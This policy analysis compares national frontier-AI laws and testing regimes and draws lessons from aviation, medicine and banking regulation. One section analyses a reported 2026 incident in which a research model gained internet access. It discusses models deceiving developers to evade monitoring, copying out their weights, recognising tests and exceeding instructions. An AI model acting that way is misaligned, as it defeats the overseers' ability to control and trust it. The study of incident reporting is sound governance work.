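Governments began to check medicines independently before sale largely because of disasters. In 1955, the American company Cutter produced polio vaccine that contained live virus. *History of ICH* (Dellepiane, 2018) reports that of the 200,000 people who received it, 70,000 fell ill and 200 were permanently paralysed. A few years later in Europe, the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. But each country wrote its own requirements, so a company had to compile a different application for each market and sometimes repeat clinical trials.

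Removing those differences took decades. The European Community began with its own members in the 1980s. In April 1990, regulators and industry associations from Europe, Japan and the United States met in Brussels and founded what is now the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), as Scientist Live's *Harmonisation gets approval for electronic technical data documents* recounts. They took another ten years to agree on the Common Technical Document, a standard format for applications.

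The common format for medicine applications is a good example of interoperability. An application has five modules. Four follow the common format and cover summaries, manufacturing quality, laboratory studies and clinical trials, while the other holds the forms each region requires. ICH has also harmonised much of the content, and EUPATI's *International Council on Harmonisation (ICH)* puts the number of guidelines at more than a hundred. Each regulator still decides for itself whether to approve a medicine, and regulators sometimes disagree. The format has lasted a quarter of a century, probably in part because regulators can use it without trusting one another's decisions.

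Factory inspections did require such trust. The EU and the United States agreed in 1998 to rely on each other's inspections of medicine factories, but they never fully implemented the deal, according to the European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026). They tried again in 2017 with an amended version, and that year the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted the inspectorates of eight EU countries. The FDA had never recognised a foreign inspectorate before, according to EMA's *EU-US mutual recognition of inspections of medicines manufacturers enters operational phase*.

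RAPS's *Germany joins EU-US GMP mutual recognition pact* explains that either side could be released from the agreement if the FDA had not assessed every member state by 15 July 2019. The FDA accepted Slovakia, the last of the 28, four days before the deadline. According to Agence Europe's *Mutual Recognition Agreement on pharmaceutical inspections finalised*, the assessments took five years. The agreement took 21 years to go from first signature to full operation, even though both partners had long experience of regulating medicines.

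In 2023 the two sides extended the agreement to veterinary medicines, for which the FDA has so far accepted 18 EU authorities, according to FDA's *European Union (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement*. But the agreement is narrow, covering only whether a factory follows good manufacturing practice and leaving each side to decide which medicines to approve. When it came into full operation, it did not yet cover vaccines or products made from blood plasma. A first agreement on AI could be just as narrow. For example, two governments might accept each other's inspections of how well a developer protects its model weights long before either accepted the other's judgment that a model was safe to release.

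### Banking

Bank supervisors built a common minimum without a treaty. The central banks of ten rich countries set up the Basel Committee in 1974, after the collapse of the German bank Herstatt left foreign banks unpaid in the middle of currency trades. The committee's main rule, the 1988 Basel Accord, requires an internationally active bank to have capital worth at least 8% of its assets, weighted by risk. Capital is roughly the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors suffer any. A bank with $100 million of ordinary company loans needs at least $8 million of capital.

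The accord resulted from the Latin American debt crisis of the 1980s, which showed how little capital some large banks had, and from complaints by American and British bankers that Japanese rivals could lend more cheaply because they needed less capital. In early 1987 the United States and Britain agreed on a joint standard, which put pressure on the other members to settle. Members had until the end of 1992 to comply, and well over a hundred countries eventually adopted some version of the rule.

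The figure of 8% has survived, though supervisors have added further requirements. Measuring the risk of banks' assets has caused more trouble. A 2004 revision let large banks use their own models to do it. In 2013, the committee reported the results of giving 32 large banks the same hypothetical loans to assess. Differences between the models alone could have moved some banks' capital ratios by as much as two percentage points in either direction from a 10% benchmark. AI capability thresholds could have the same problem if every developer measured capability in its own way.

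The committee also cannot make anyone comply. It reviews members' rules and publishes the results. In 2014 it judged the EU's version "materially non-compliant", but the EU suffered no penalty. After the 2008 financial crisis, the committee wrote stricter rules and completed the final parts in 2017. The EU, Britain and the United States have all postponed or reworked some of those final parts.

### How well the comparisons fit AI

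| | Civil aviation | Medicines | Banking | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of change | Designs last decades; the 737 MAX took nearly five years to certify | Often ten years or more to develop a medicine | Products change quickly, but the basic business does not | Capacity for software tasks doubles every four to seven months |
| Producers | Two companies dominate large airliners | Thousands of factories | Thousands of banks | A few companies, many of them in the United States and China |
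| Military value | High, but in separate aircraft | Mostly low | Low | High, and in the same models |
| What counts as a failure | A crash | Harm to patients, which may take years to appear | A bank that cannot pay | No agreed definition |

Pace is the most obvious problem. The 2013 ICAO paper proposed amending each set of standards at most once a year, because governments could not keep up. That is too slow for AI. Some reported differences took 22 months to appear, and in that time agents' capacity for software tasks would double three to five times.

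Separating rules that change slowly from those that change fast would help. The duty to test a model and report the results could stand in a law or treaty for twenty years, while a technical body revised the tests every few months. Even small details belong in the text that is easier to change. The United States and Thailand have pointed out to ICAO that once it publishes a standard with a starting date, moving the date requires another amendment. Faveri and colleagues suggest matching the kind of document to the maturity of the technology, with informal technical reports for new kinds of system and formal standards only once people agree on how to assess them. By that rule, very little about frontier models is ready for a formal standard, which is a problem for a protocol because it needs at least a few tests that everyone must run.

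Aviation is the closest match to AI in number of producers. This partly helps, because a dozen or so developers are easier to track than thousands of banks. But when an industry has few producers, they hold much of the expertise. The FAA let Boeing employees do some of its certification work, and the review panel found signs of "undue pressures" on them. An AI institute that depends on a developer's staff to set up its tests could face a similar problem. A government with only one or two such companies also has a strong interest in getting their products approved abroad, as the Gulfstream dispute shows.

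The precedents help least with AI's military value. The Chicago Convention applies only to civil aircraft and excludes those in military, customs and police service. This works because fighter jets and airliners are different machines, whereas a hospital and an intelligence agency can use the same AI model. Kerry and colleagues argue that this sets AI apart both from electricity, which posed no immediate security risk, and from nuclear energy, which never had such a broad range of uses. If an AI protocol copied the aviation exemption, a government could exempt nearly any frontier model by putting it to military use. Nuclear inspection is a closer comparison on this point, though it has problems of its own.

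Governments also need to agree on what counts as a failure. Even in aviation, where a crash is unmistakable, accident investigation is among the weakest areas in ICAO's audits, with an average score of 56% in the *USOAP Report 2022-2024*. Some AI failures are equally plain, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. It is much less clear whether a model has failed when it scores just below a threshold but shows signs that it recognised the test, or whether an agent has failed when it exceeds its instructions but does no damage. Until governments settle such cases, they cannot compare accident records as aviation authorities do, and they will have trouble telling whose rules work better. A shared vocabulary therefore matters more in AI than its place at the bottom of the scale suggests.

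AI has one advantage over medicines, because most national rules for frontier AI are only a few years old, whereas drug regulators had to undo differences that had become entrenched over about thirty years.

### An example with ten jurisdictions

Suppose ten jurisdictions want to accept one another's safety tests. Doing so in pairs would take 45 agreements (10 × 9 ÷ 2). Each jurisdiction would also have to assess the institutes of the other nine, for a total of 90 assessments. Joining a common protocol would instead take ten accessions. An eleventh jurisdiction would need ten more agreements under the pairwise system but only one accession under the protocol. The numbers are equal with three jurisdictions, which would need either three agreements or three accessions.

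The comparison somewhat overstates the protocol's advantage. All ten governments have to agree on the text, so one reluctant government can delay or weaken it, while two governments that trust each other can sign a bilateral agreement without waiting for the rest. Joining a protocol also does not make an institute competent, so the institutes would still have to assess one another. The FDA assessed 28 inspectorates in five years, and at that rate one institute would need more than a year and a half to assess nine others. A joint team could assess each institute once, which would cut 90 assessments to ten, but only if all ten governments trusted the team.

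On the other hand, frontier AI does not currently need all 45 agreements. Suppose that only two of the ten jurisdictions have frontier developers, and that each of those two tests its own companies' models. An agreement between any two of the other eight would be pointless, because neither would have test results for the other to recognise. That rules out 28 pairs (8 × 7 ÷ 2) and leaves 17 agreements worth negotiating. Seventeen is manageable, but one of them would probably have to be between the United States and China, which would be harder to negotiate.

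The history of the Basel Accord suggests a way to combine the methods. Two or three governments could agree on a text and write it so that others can join without reopening it. Later members would save years of negotiation but would have had no say in the rules.

### The case for keeping rules different

Nobody knows yet which AI rules work, and if every country adopted the same rules, there would be nothing to compare them with. One country might decide which models to test by the computing power used in training, another by the results of a quick preliminary test, and a third by the size of the company. After a few years, all three could see which method had caught dangerous models and which had mainly produced paperwork. Kerry and colleagues value overlapping efforts partly because they serve as "natural experiments", some of which will fail.

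The value of national experiments is a strong argument against harmonisation but a weak one against looser agreement. Countries learn from each other's experiments only if they can compare the results, which would be very difficult with ten definitions of a serious incident. A common minimum does rule out experiments that offer less protection than it requires, but dangerous models cross borders so easily that other countries would share the harm if such an experiment failed. Faveri and colleagues, who favour closer agreement, call it "naïve at best" to impose detailed consistency on countries from above.

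A shared rule can also spread a mistake. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) examined the rule for approving changes to an existing aircraft, which leading aviation authorities had harmonised. Boeing had to show that the parts it changed, and the areas those changes affected, were safe, but it did not have to reassess the rest of a design from 1967. The reviewers found that the FAA had followed the rule, and that the rule worked well for separate changes but did not adequately capture their cumulative effect. Another authority following the same rule could easily have missed the same problem.

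Similarly, the 1988 Basel accord on banking let banks hold no capital against the bonds of rich-country governments, on the assumption that these were safe. European banks bought a great deal of Greek government debt under this rule, and in 2012 private holders lost more than half of its face value.

Separate checks by several regulators can be less likely to miss a dangerous ability than one shared test, but they also raise more false alarms. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that three regulators test a model independently and each has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability. The chance that all three miss it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or less than 1%, compared with 20% if they all rely on one shared test. But if each regulator has a 5% chance of wrongly blocking a harmless model, the chance that at least one does so is about 14%. The figure of less than 1% also holds only if the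 checks are independent, which they are not if all three regulators read the same summary from the developer.

Countries can share rules and still make their own judgements. After the second 737 MAX crash, China grounded the aircraft the next day, the EU a day later, and the United States the day after that. All three belonged to the same treaty, but each had kept the authority to act on its own. An AI protocol could have every institute run a common core of tests and encourage each to add others that it keeps secret from developers. Institutes would have to share warnings quickly, because blocking a model in one country does not protect people in others. A common rule is also quicker to fix once someone finds a fault, provided that members can amend it without years of negotiation.

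The hardest objection to answer comes from small and poor countries. Large states tend to write common rules around their own institutions. The central banks of ten rich countries started the Basel Committee, and ICH began with regulators and companies from the three largest medicines markets. Even in aviation, where every member has a vote, 52% of the states that ICAO had audited by 2013 had no formal training programme for the staff involved. Few countries have an institute that can test a frontier model. If a protocol required one, most countries would either be kept out or sign something they could not carry out.

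Small states would not clearly be better off if every country set its own rules. A developer may decide not to sell in a small market that requires an unusual test. Faveri and colleagues also argue that fragmented rules favour large companies, which can afford to build a separate version for each market. Their example is the rivalry between two incompatible mobile-phone standards in the 1990s, during which companies such as Nokia and Qualcomm prospered while smaller handset makers could not afford to support both. Google's philanthropic arm funded their study, but this argument does not obviously serve Google.

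Recognition could suit small countries well, because a government without its own institute could rely on tests run by a foreign one. It would then have to trust an institute in a larger country, quite possibly the country where the developer is based. That would be easier to accept if the small country had a vote on which tests the institute must run and kept the right to refuse a model that had passed them.

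## How far existing national rules agree

The European Union, California and South Korea each have a law in force that singles out developers of the most capable AI models. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. China mostly regulates AI as a service offered to the public. The US federal government, Britain and Japan rely on developers to cooperate, although the US government showed in June 2026 that it had other means.

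### Laws aimed at frontier developers

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Stricter duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Developers of these models must evaluate them, including by red-teaming, reduce the risks they find, protect the weights and report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the Commission's AI Office.

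A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, details how AI developers can comply with the EU's AI Act. It names four dangers that developers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The Act requires developers to report serious incidents without "undue delay", and the Code sets the deadlines: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for most other serious harm. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused.

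These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to fine developers since 2 August 2026. For models on sale before the duties began, developers have until August 2027 to comply. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the Act's requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as recruitment software, but those are separate from the rules for general-purpose models.

California's law matters because most of the leading American developers have their headquarters there. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. Companies that also have annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework with their own thresholds and safeguards. They must publish summaries of their risk assessments by the time they release a model. Every three months,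 or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from using their models internally.

The law lets the state's attorney general sue a large company for breaking its own framework, which addresses one weakness of the Seoul commitments. It does not prescribe a test, and the company still chooses its thresholds. The company can change them, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Smaller companies that train frontier models must also report incidents, though the penalty clause mentions only large companies.

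New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment brought the act closer to California's law, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. Long passages of the amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, match the Californian text word for word, including the definitions of a frontier model and a critical safety incident. The two laws differ mostly in enforcement. New York allows 72 hours to report an incident, while California allows 15 days, and New York fines repeat offenders up to $3 million. New York also requires large developers to register with a new office in its Department of Financial Services and pay a share of that office's costs.

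A developer could meet both deadlines by writing one report within 72 hours and sending it to both states. This interoperability came from one legislature copying another. Both laws also let the state designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least equivalent to its own, and a developer that follows the federal rule then counts as complying with the state's. A shared protocol could borrow this provision. As written, it does not let either state designate a foreign rule, so a report to the EU's AI Office would not count.

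The state laws may not last. A bipartisan draft bill in Congress would temporarily override certain state AI laws, as the law firm Pillsbury noted in June 2026.

South Korea's AI Framework Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its strictest safety duties apply to systems that were trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, use the most advanced technology, and could significantly affect people's lives, safety or rights. A company with such a system must assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a process for handling safety incidents, and show the Ministry of Science and ICT what it has done. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the ministry promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

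### China's rules and voluntary testing elsewhere

Chinese rules apply mainly when a company offers generative AI to the public in mainland China. Since August 2023, services that can influence public opinion have needed a security assessment and registration with the Cyberspace Administration of China. A national standard in effect since November 2025 describes what providers should test, and much of it concerns forbidden content, discrimination and personal data.

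China addresses the gravest dangers in a different document, the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, a national standards committee, published the second version in September 2025. The framework covers loss of control and the misuse of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but it is guidance and carries no penalties. China's general rule for cybersecurity incidents also sets shorter reporting deadlines than any of the Western AI laws. Network operators must report larger incidents within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure must do so within one.

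In the United States, President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told federal agencies to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer may ask the government whether an unreleased model is a "covered frontier model" and, if it is, give officials access for up to 30 days. The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model is covered, using a classified benchmark that measures only cyber capabilities. The access period comes before the developer shares the model with "other trusted partners", a selected early group, so it may end some time before public release. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

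Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models by agreement with developers. In April 2026 it examined Anthropic's Claude Mythos and showed that the model could exploit security weaknesses, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Japan has its own institute, and its 2025 AI Promotion Act lets the government investigate problems and advise companies but not fine them.

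| | EU | US federal order | California and New York | China | South Korea | UK and Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Companies placing general-purpose models on the EU market | Developers who volunteer | Frontier developers; most duties only above $500m revenue | Providers of generative AI to the public | Companies whose systems affect the Korean market or users | Developers who volunteer |
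| Compute or capability trigger | Over 10²⁵ operations, or designation | Classified level of cyber capability | Over 10²⁶ operations | No binding trigger; public service is what counts | 10²⁶ operations, plus criteria on technology and impact | None in law |
| Required test | Evaluation, including red-teaming | None; up to 30 days' access offered | Whatever the company's own framework promises | Security assessment, largely of content | Risk assessment over the system's life | None |
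| Reporting deadline | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | None in the order | California 15 days, New York 72 hours; both 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 1 or 4 hours for larger cyber incidents; nothing specific to frontier models | No fixed period in the Act | None for frontier models |
| Regulator | European Commission's AI Office | NSA decides which models are covered | Office of Emergency Services (California); Department of Financial Services (New York) | Cyberspace Administration of China | Ministry of Science and ICT | None; national AI institutes test |
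| Penalty | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | None in the order | Up to $1m per violation; in New York up to $3m for repeats | Suspension of the service; fines under other laws | Up to 30m won, with a grace period | None |

Because compute thresholds differ, the same model can face different duties in different places. Suppose a start-up with revenue of $200 million trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations and sells it in Europe, California and South Korea. Europe requires a full evaluation, but the model falls below the threshold in the other two. If the next model takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations, California's rules cover it, but the start-up is too small to need a safety framework and only has to publish basic facts and report incidents. In South Korea, whether the model is covered depends on the other two criteria. These differences are inconvenient but would hardly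 prevent a shared protocol. The more serious problem is probably that compute measures the effort that went into a model rather than its danger. A developer that distils a stronger model can produce one with dangerous abilities while staying below every threshold in the table.

The penalties differ far more than the thresholds. For a company with annual revenue of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million in the European Union, $1 million per violation in California, and about $20,000 in South Korea. A developer facing conflicting rules would have an obvious reason to satisfy the European Commission first.

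### When a research model got online

On 20 September 2026, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. The pause lasted until 1 October, as the company recounted in *Managing frontier AI risk* that November. This was separate from the summer's break-in at Hugging Face. Assuming for this comparison that the model did no damage, nobody was hurt and the weights stayed inside the company, which governments would OpenAI have had to tell?

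California comes closest to requiring a report. Its law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm. Two of these, tampering with or stealing a model's weights and losing control of a model, count only if they result in death or injury. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has materialised, and the risk must be one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth kind, which requires no harm, is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

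Whether OpenAI had to report the incident to California depends on how the model got online. If it used a connection that somebody had left open, OpenAI probably didn't have to file a report. If it disguised what it was doing, OpenAI may have had to tell the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery. Counting from the day the pause began, the deadline would have been 5 October, four days after the company had resumed work. The public might not learn of such a report, because California exempts these reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027.

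New York's law was not yet in force. Under its 72-hour limit, the same report would have been due on 23 September, if the law applied. The law covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York State, so it might not cover a research model running elsewhere.

The EU's AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. OpenAI might still have had to file a report if the research model was a version of one it already sold in Europe, because the Code of Practice covers such models throughout their life. But the Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious damage to health or property, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The Code's five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches applies when a model copies its own weights out of the company. Limited internet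 access alone would probably not qualify.

South Korea's Act applies to foreign companies only where their conduct affects the Korean market or Korean users, and an unreleased model in an American laboratory would not obviously affect either. China's rules did not apply because OpenAI was not offering the model there. A Chinese laboratory with the same problem might have had to report it as a cybersecurity incident within four hours, but only if the incident was large enough, and an incident that caused no damage probably would not qualify. The US executive order contains no reporting duty. In Britain and Japan, OpenAI could have informed the national institute as a courtesy.

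On these assumptions, only California's law might have required a report of the event that stopped OpenAI's most advanced work for eleven days, and no foreign government had a legal right to be told about it. California could not easily have passed a report abroad either, because the bodies to which its law lets officials forward reports are all American. New York's law allows its office to inform "other governmental entities", which may be broad enough to include a foreign institute.

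A small change in the facts would change which laws apply. If the model had copied its weights to an outside server, the Code of Practice would require a report within five days, assuming the Act applied to the model. California would still not count the loss of the weights as a critical incident unless someone died or was injured, though it might count the deception involved. The Californian statute also defines a critical incident in two ways. Theft of weights that damages only property is critical under the section that protects whistleblowers but not under the section on reporting.

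Legislators had some reason to define incidents narrowly, since reports of misconfigured networks could overwhelm a regulator with a small staff. But regulators can learn from near misses without anyone being harmed, and few governments collect reports of them. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries on evidence up to the end of August 2026 and found that fewer than 30%, or at most seven, had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. After a series of containment failures, Mackenzie Arnold of the legal research institute LawAI called for mandatory reporting with powers to investigate, arguing that companies' voluntary reports had "proven insufficient".

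### An American framework that others cannot read

To align with another country's testing procedure, a government needs to know what triggers a test, what the test involves and who receives the result. Very little of this is public for the US federal framework. The administration finalised the framework in August 2026 but had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that, around the start of November, the White House's cyber office declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite an agreement in September.

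Some of the secrecy is sensible. If a hacking benchmark were published, developers would know what to train for and attackers might learn what works. This justifies hiding the test questions, but it is a much weaker reason to hide the definition of a covered model, the timetable or the list of people with access. A foreign government could align with all three without seeing the questions.

The secrecy also makes the results hard to use. The NSA sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) objects that no outsider validates the decision. In June the administration reportedly told the Commerce Department body that evaluates advanced models to stop publishing reports on their capabilities (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). If that instruction stands, other countries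 have lost a source of American test results to compare with their own.

Allies do not know whether the White House's AI framework includes them. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government could qualify as a trusted partner with early access; the EU declined to comment and Britain did not reply. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed as unresolved whether the framework even allows developers to share models with other governments. Close intelligence partners may have learned more in private, but that would not help Brazil or Kenya, or a British regulator who had to justify a decision in public.

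### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, ten days after the executive order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Ferren recounts in *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War to Itself* that the administration cited national security and barred foreign nationals from using them. US export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the ban may have covered a French engineer in San Francisco as well as one in Paris. Anthropic withdrew both models from all users, including Americans, presumably because it could not reliably sort users by nationality. Customers lost access to Fable 5 three days after its launch on 9 June and were without it for nineteen days, until 1 July.

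The order met one need of a shared protocol, because somebody with authority stopped a release within days. But there was no published threshold that the models had crossed, and no public test that Anthropic could have passed to get them back. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog argues that export law is a strained basis for the order. The answers a model might give a foreign user do not exist yet, and the Commerce Department's export bureau has held that potential access alone does not count as a release. A Biden administration rule would have created a control category for model weights, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025.

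The motive is also disputed. A commentator quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that the administration was continuing a feud with Anthropic over military uses of its models. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a hostile source, concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

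Users abroad suddenly lost service, though no law in their own countries had caused the loss and no authority there could reverse it. They presumably still had Anthropic's older models, since the order concerned only the newest two. For foreign governments, the effect on testing was probably worse than the loss of service. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the limits on foreign access also restricted AI safety institutes outside the United States. Britain's institute had tested an earlier Mythos model only two months before. It is not known how many evaluations the ban interrupted.

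The order could also have conflicted with European law. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand access to a general-purpose model in order to evaluate it, and to fine a developer that refuses. A similar American order today would forbid the company to give access to the Commission's evaluators, most of whom are foreign nationals. The company could obey both governments only by withdrawing the model from Europe. A shared protocol would have to resolve this conflict in advance, for instance by guaranteeing that members' institutes keep their access for testing while an export restriction is in force.

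The next large release, OpenAI's GPT-5.6, went more quietly. On 26 June OpenAI offered it only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress regards the two episodes as licensing in all but name. That seems a fair description of how the companies now have to behave, even though the order's text disclaims licensing. Other countries cannot align with the written rule, so they are left to align with American practice, which they have to infer case by case.

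### Do the rules already converge?

The Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, argues that governments agree more than they admit. Its case appears in GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. The group says that governments with very different political systems worry about the same four dangers, which are also the four in the European Code of Practice. It also says they are settling on a compute threshold of about 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations, testing before release, and prompt reporting of serious incidents, perhaps within 72 hours. The group is campaigning for a global compact, so it has an interest in finding agreement.

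Existing rules largely agree on the dangers. California's and New York's laws cover weapons, autonomous cyberattacks and models that evade control, though not manipulation. China's framework includes loss of control and weapons of mass destruction. Despite working under very different governments, the officials who drafted these texts would have little trouble agreeing on a list of what to test for. That would help any negotiation, since the list would otherwise be an early source of dispute.

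There is less evidence for a common threshold. California, New York and South Korea set theirs at 10²⁶ operations, and the GCSP article reports that China's framework has a tier for advanced systems near the same figure. But the EU's threshold is ten times lower, and the US federal order uses a secret measure of capability. Qiao and colleagues, whose report came from a programme involving many Chinese companies and research institutes, deliberately define frontier AI without a fixed compute threshold.

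The claim is wrong about testing before release, at least as a description of law. Of the regimes in the table, only the EU's clearly requires developers to test a model for all the gravest dangers. California holds companies to tests they design themselves. South Korea requires a risk assessment, but its penalties are too small to worry a large developer. The American federal framework is voluntary and measures only cyber capabilities, so the ability to help someone make a pathogen would not bring a model under it. The article also cites frameworks from the Shanghai AI Lab and from G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, but neither framework binds any other developer.

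The article also overstates the existing duties to report incidents. It says California's law requires reports of stolen weights and loss of control, but omits the condition that someone must have died or been injured. Given that condition, the September episode shows how little the existing duties might cover.

A broader reason for doubt is Qiao and colleagues' finding that most of the 24 countries they assessed had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical evaluation, verification and accountability. The assessment used only public information, so it would underrate a government that tests in secret, as the United States increasingly does. Still, the finding is not surprising, because setting up an office is easier than testing a frontier model.

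A developer selling in several of these markets can already reuse much of its compliance work. One risk assessment written to the European standard would supply most of what California and New York require developers to publish, and would be a sound start in South Korea. This overlap is a fair basis for interoperability among those four jurisdictions. It does not extend to the American federal test, whose results the government shares only with developers it chooses, or to China's binding assessments, which mostly cover other subjects.

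## Whether safety tests in different countries give comparable results

A developer can reuse one test report in several countries only if each government can rely on its results. Suppose two governments adopt the same capability threshold, but when their institutes test the same model, one finds it above the threshold and the other finds it below. The model would then be regulated differently in each country despite the shared threshold. A government could also protect a domestic developer from regulation by choosing a less demanding test. Mutual recognition would make this worse, because the other country would have to accept the result.

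### One model, two verdicts

Suppose a developer must add safeguards once its model solves 20% of a fixed set of hacking tasks. A new model has an 8% chance of solving each task on any one attempt. One institute gives it one attempt per task, records about 8%, and clears it. Another allows ten independent attempts per task and counts the task as solved if any of them succeeds. The chance of failing all ten is 0.92¹⁰, or about 43%, so this institute records about 57% and does not clear the model.

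Chance does not explain the gap, since with 100 tasks it would usually move the first result by no more than about five points either way. Three attempts are enough to change the verdict, rather than ten, because they already give a result of about 22%.

Neither institute has made a mistake. They used different measures, which testers call pass@1 and pass@10, and which one is more useful depends on the danger. Pass@10 is more realistic for a hacker who can run the model all night and see at once whether an attack has worked, because he needs only one success. The 8% figure, which is pass@1, is more realistic for someone who gets a single chance or cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one.

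The example assumes that all the tasks are equally hard for the model. If it could always solve eight tasks in a hundred and never the other 92, it would score 8% with one attempt or ten. Real models fall in between. In *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave two models ten attempts at each of 79 hacking tasks. One model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others in 45 of the tasks, and the other did so in 39. So for roughly half the tasks, the result could depend on how many attempts the tester allowed.

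This particular problem is fairly cheap to fix. If an institute runs ten attempts at each task and shares the outcome of every attempt, any government can work out both the one-attempt and ten-attempt figures and apply whichever its law requires. A government cannot work out the ten-attempt figure from only one attempt per task.

### Ten governments that test together

The Network, a group of national AI institutes and similar government offices, has looked hardest for such differences. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India are not members. The members launched it in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, building on a statement that governments had made at the Seoul summit that May, according to its *Mission statement* (2024).

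After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to "evolving priorities". The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their own names. The new name describes the work more accurately, since the members compare ways of measuring models and leave each government to decide which results are too dangerous. The Network has no power over developers or its own members.

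American officials take part in the group to advance practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency.

The members have published the results of three joint exercises:

| | First exercise | Second exercise | Third exercise |
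|---|---|---|---|
| Date | October–November 2024 | First results February 2025, full language report June 2025 (reissued January 2026) | Report January 2026 |
| Models tested | Llama-3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Two unnamed models in each strand |
| Subject | School mathematics, reading, multilingual ability | Handling of harmful requests; hacking | Agents' handling of fraud and private data; hacking |
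| Languages | Fourteen, in one of the tests | Ten | Nine |
| Who ran the tests | United States, UK, Singapore | Singapore, with repeats by Japan and Australia; UK for hacking | Singapore; UK, EU and Australia for hacking |

The members say they were studying the tests more than the models. The models were not the most dangerous available, and none of the three exercises covered biological weapons, where a disagreement could matter most.

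### What has to match

The first exercise showed that small differences in how a test is run can change a score. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported that three institutes gave the same model the same school mathematics problems, each after showing it eight worked examples. The American institute recorded 96.4% and the Singaporean one 89.9%. Their engineers shared code and transcripts and found that the gap came from how each program picked the final answer out of the model's text and how much room the model had for its reasoning. After the institutes aligned these settings, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

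In a reading test, the same institutes deliberately gave the model different instructions. The American institute asked it to reason step by step and spent extra time improving the prompt. It recorded a score of 82.7 out of 100, while Singapore recorded 77.5 and Britain 73.3. If a score of 80 had required action, only the United States would have had to act. These governments were friendly, their experts met every week, and anyone could download the model they tested. Two regulators who saw only each other's final scores would have been very unlikely to find the cause of the difference.

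In the third exercise, the choice of tasks affected the hacking scores more than anything else the testers varied. Seah and colleagues used two public collections, Intercode and the much harder Cybench. One of the two models solved over half of the Intercode tasks using at most 125,000 tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Neither model solved much more than 5% of the Cybench tasks, even with a slightly higher token limit. A threshold of "20% of hacking tasks" therefore has no fixed meaning until governments name the tasks. Developers may train on tasks that are public, but a country outside the group cannot check results from tasks that institutes keep private.

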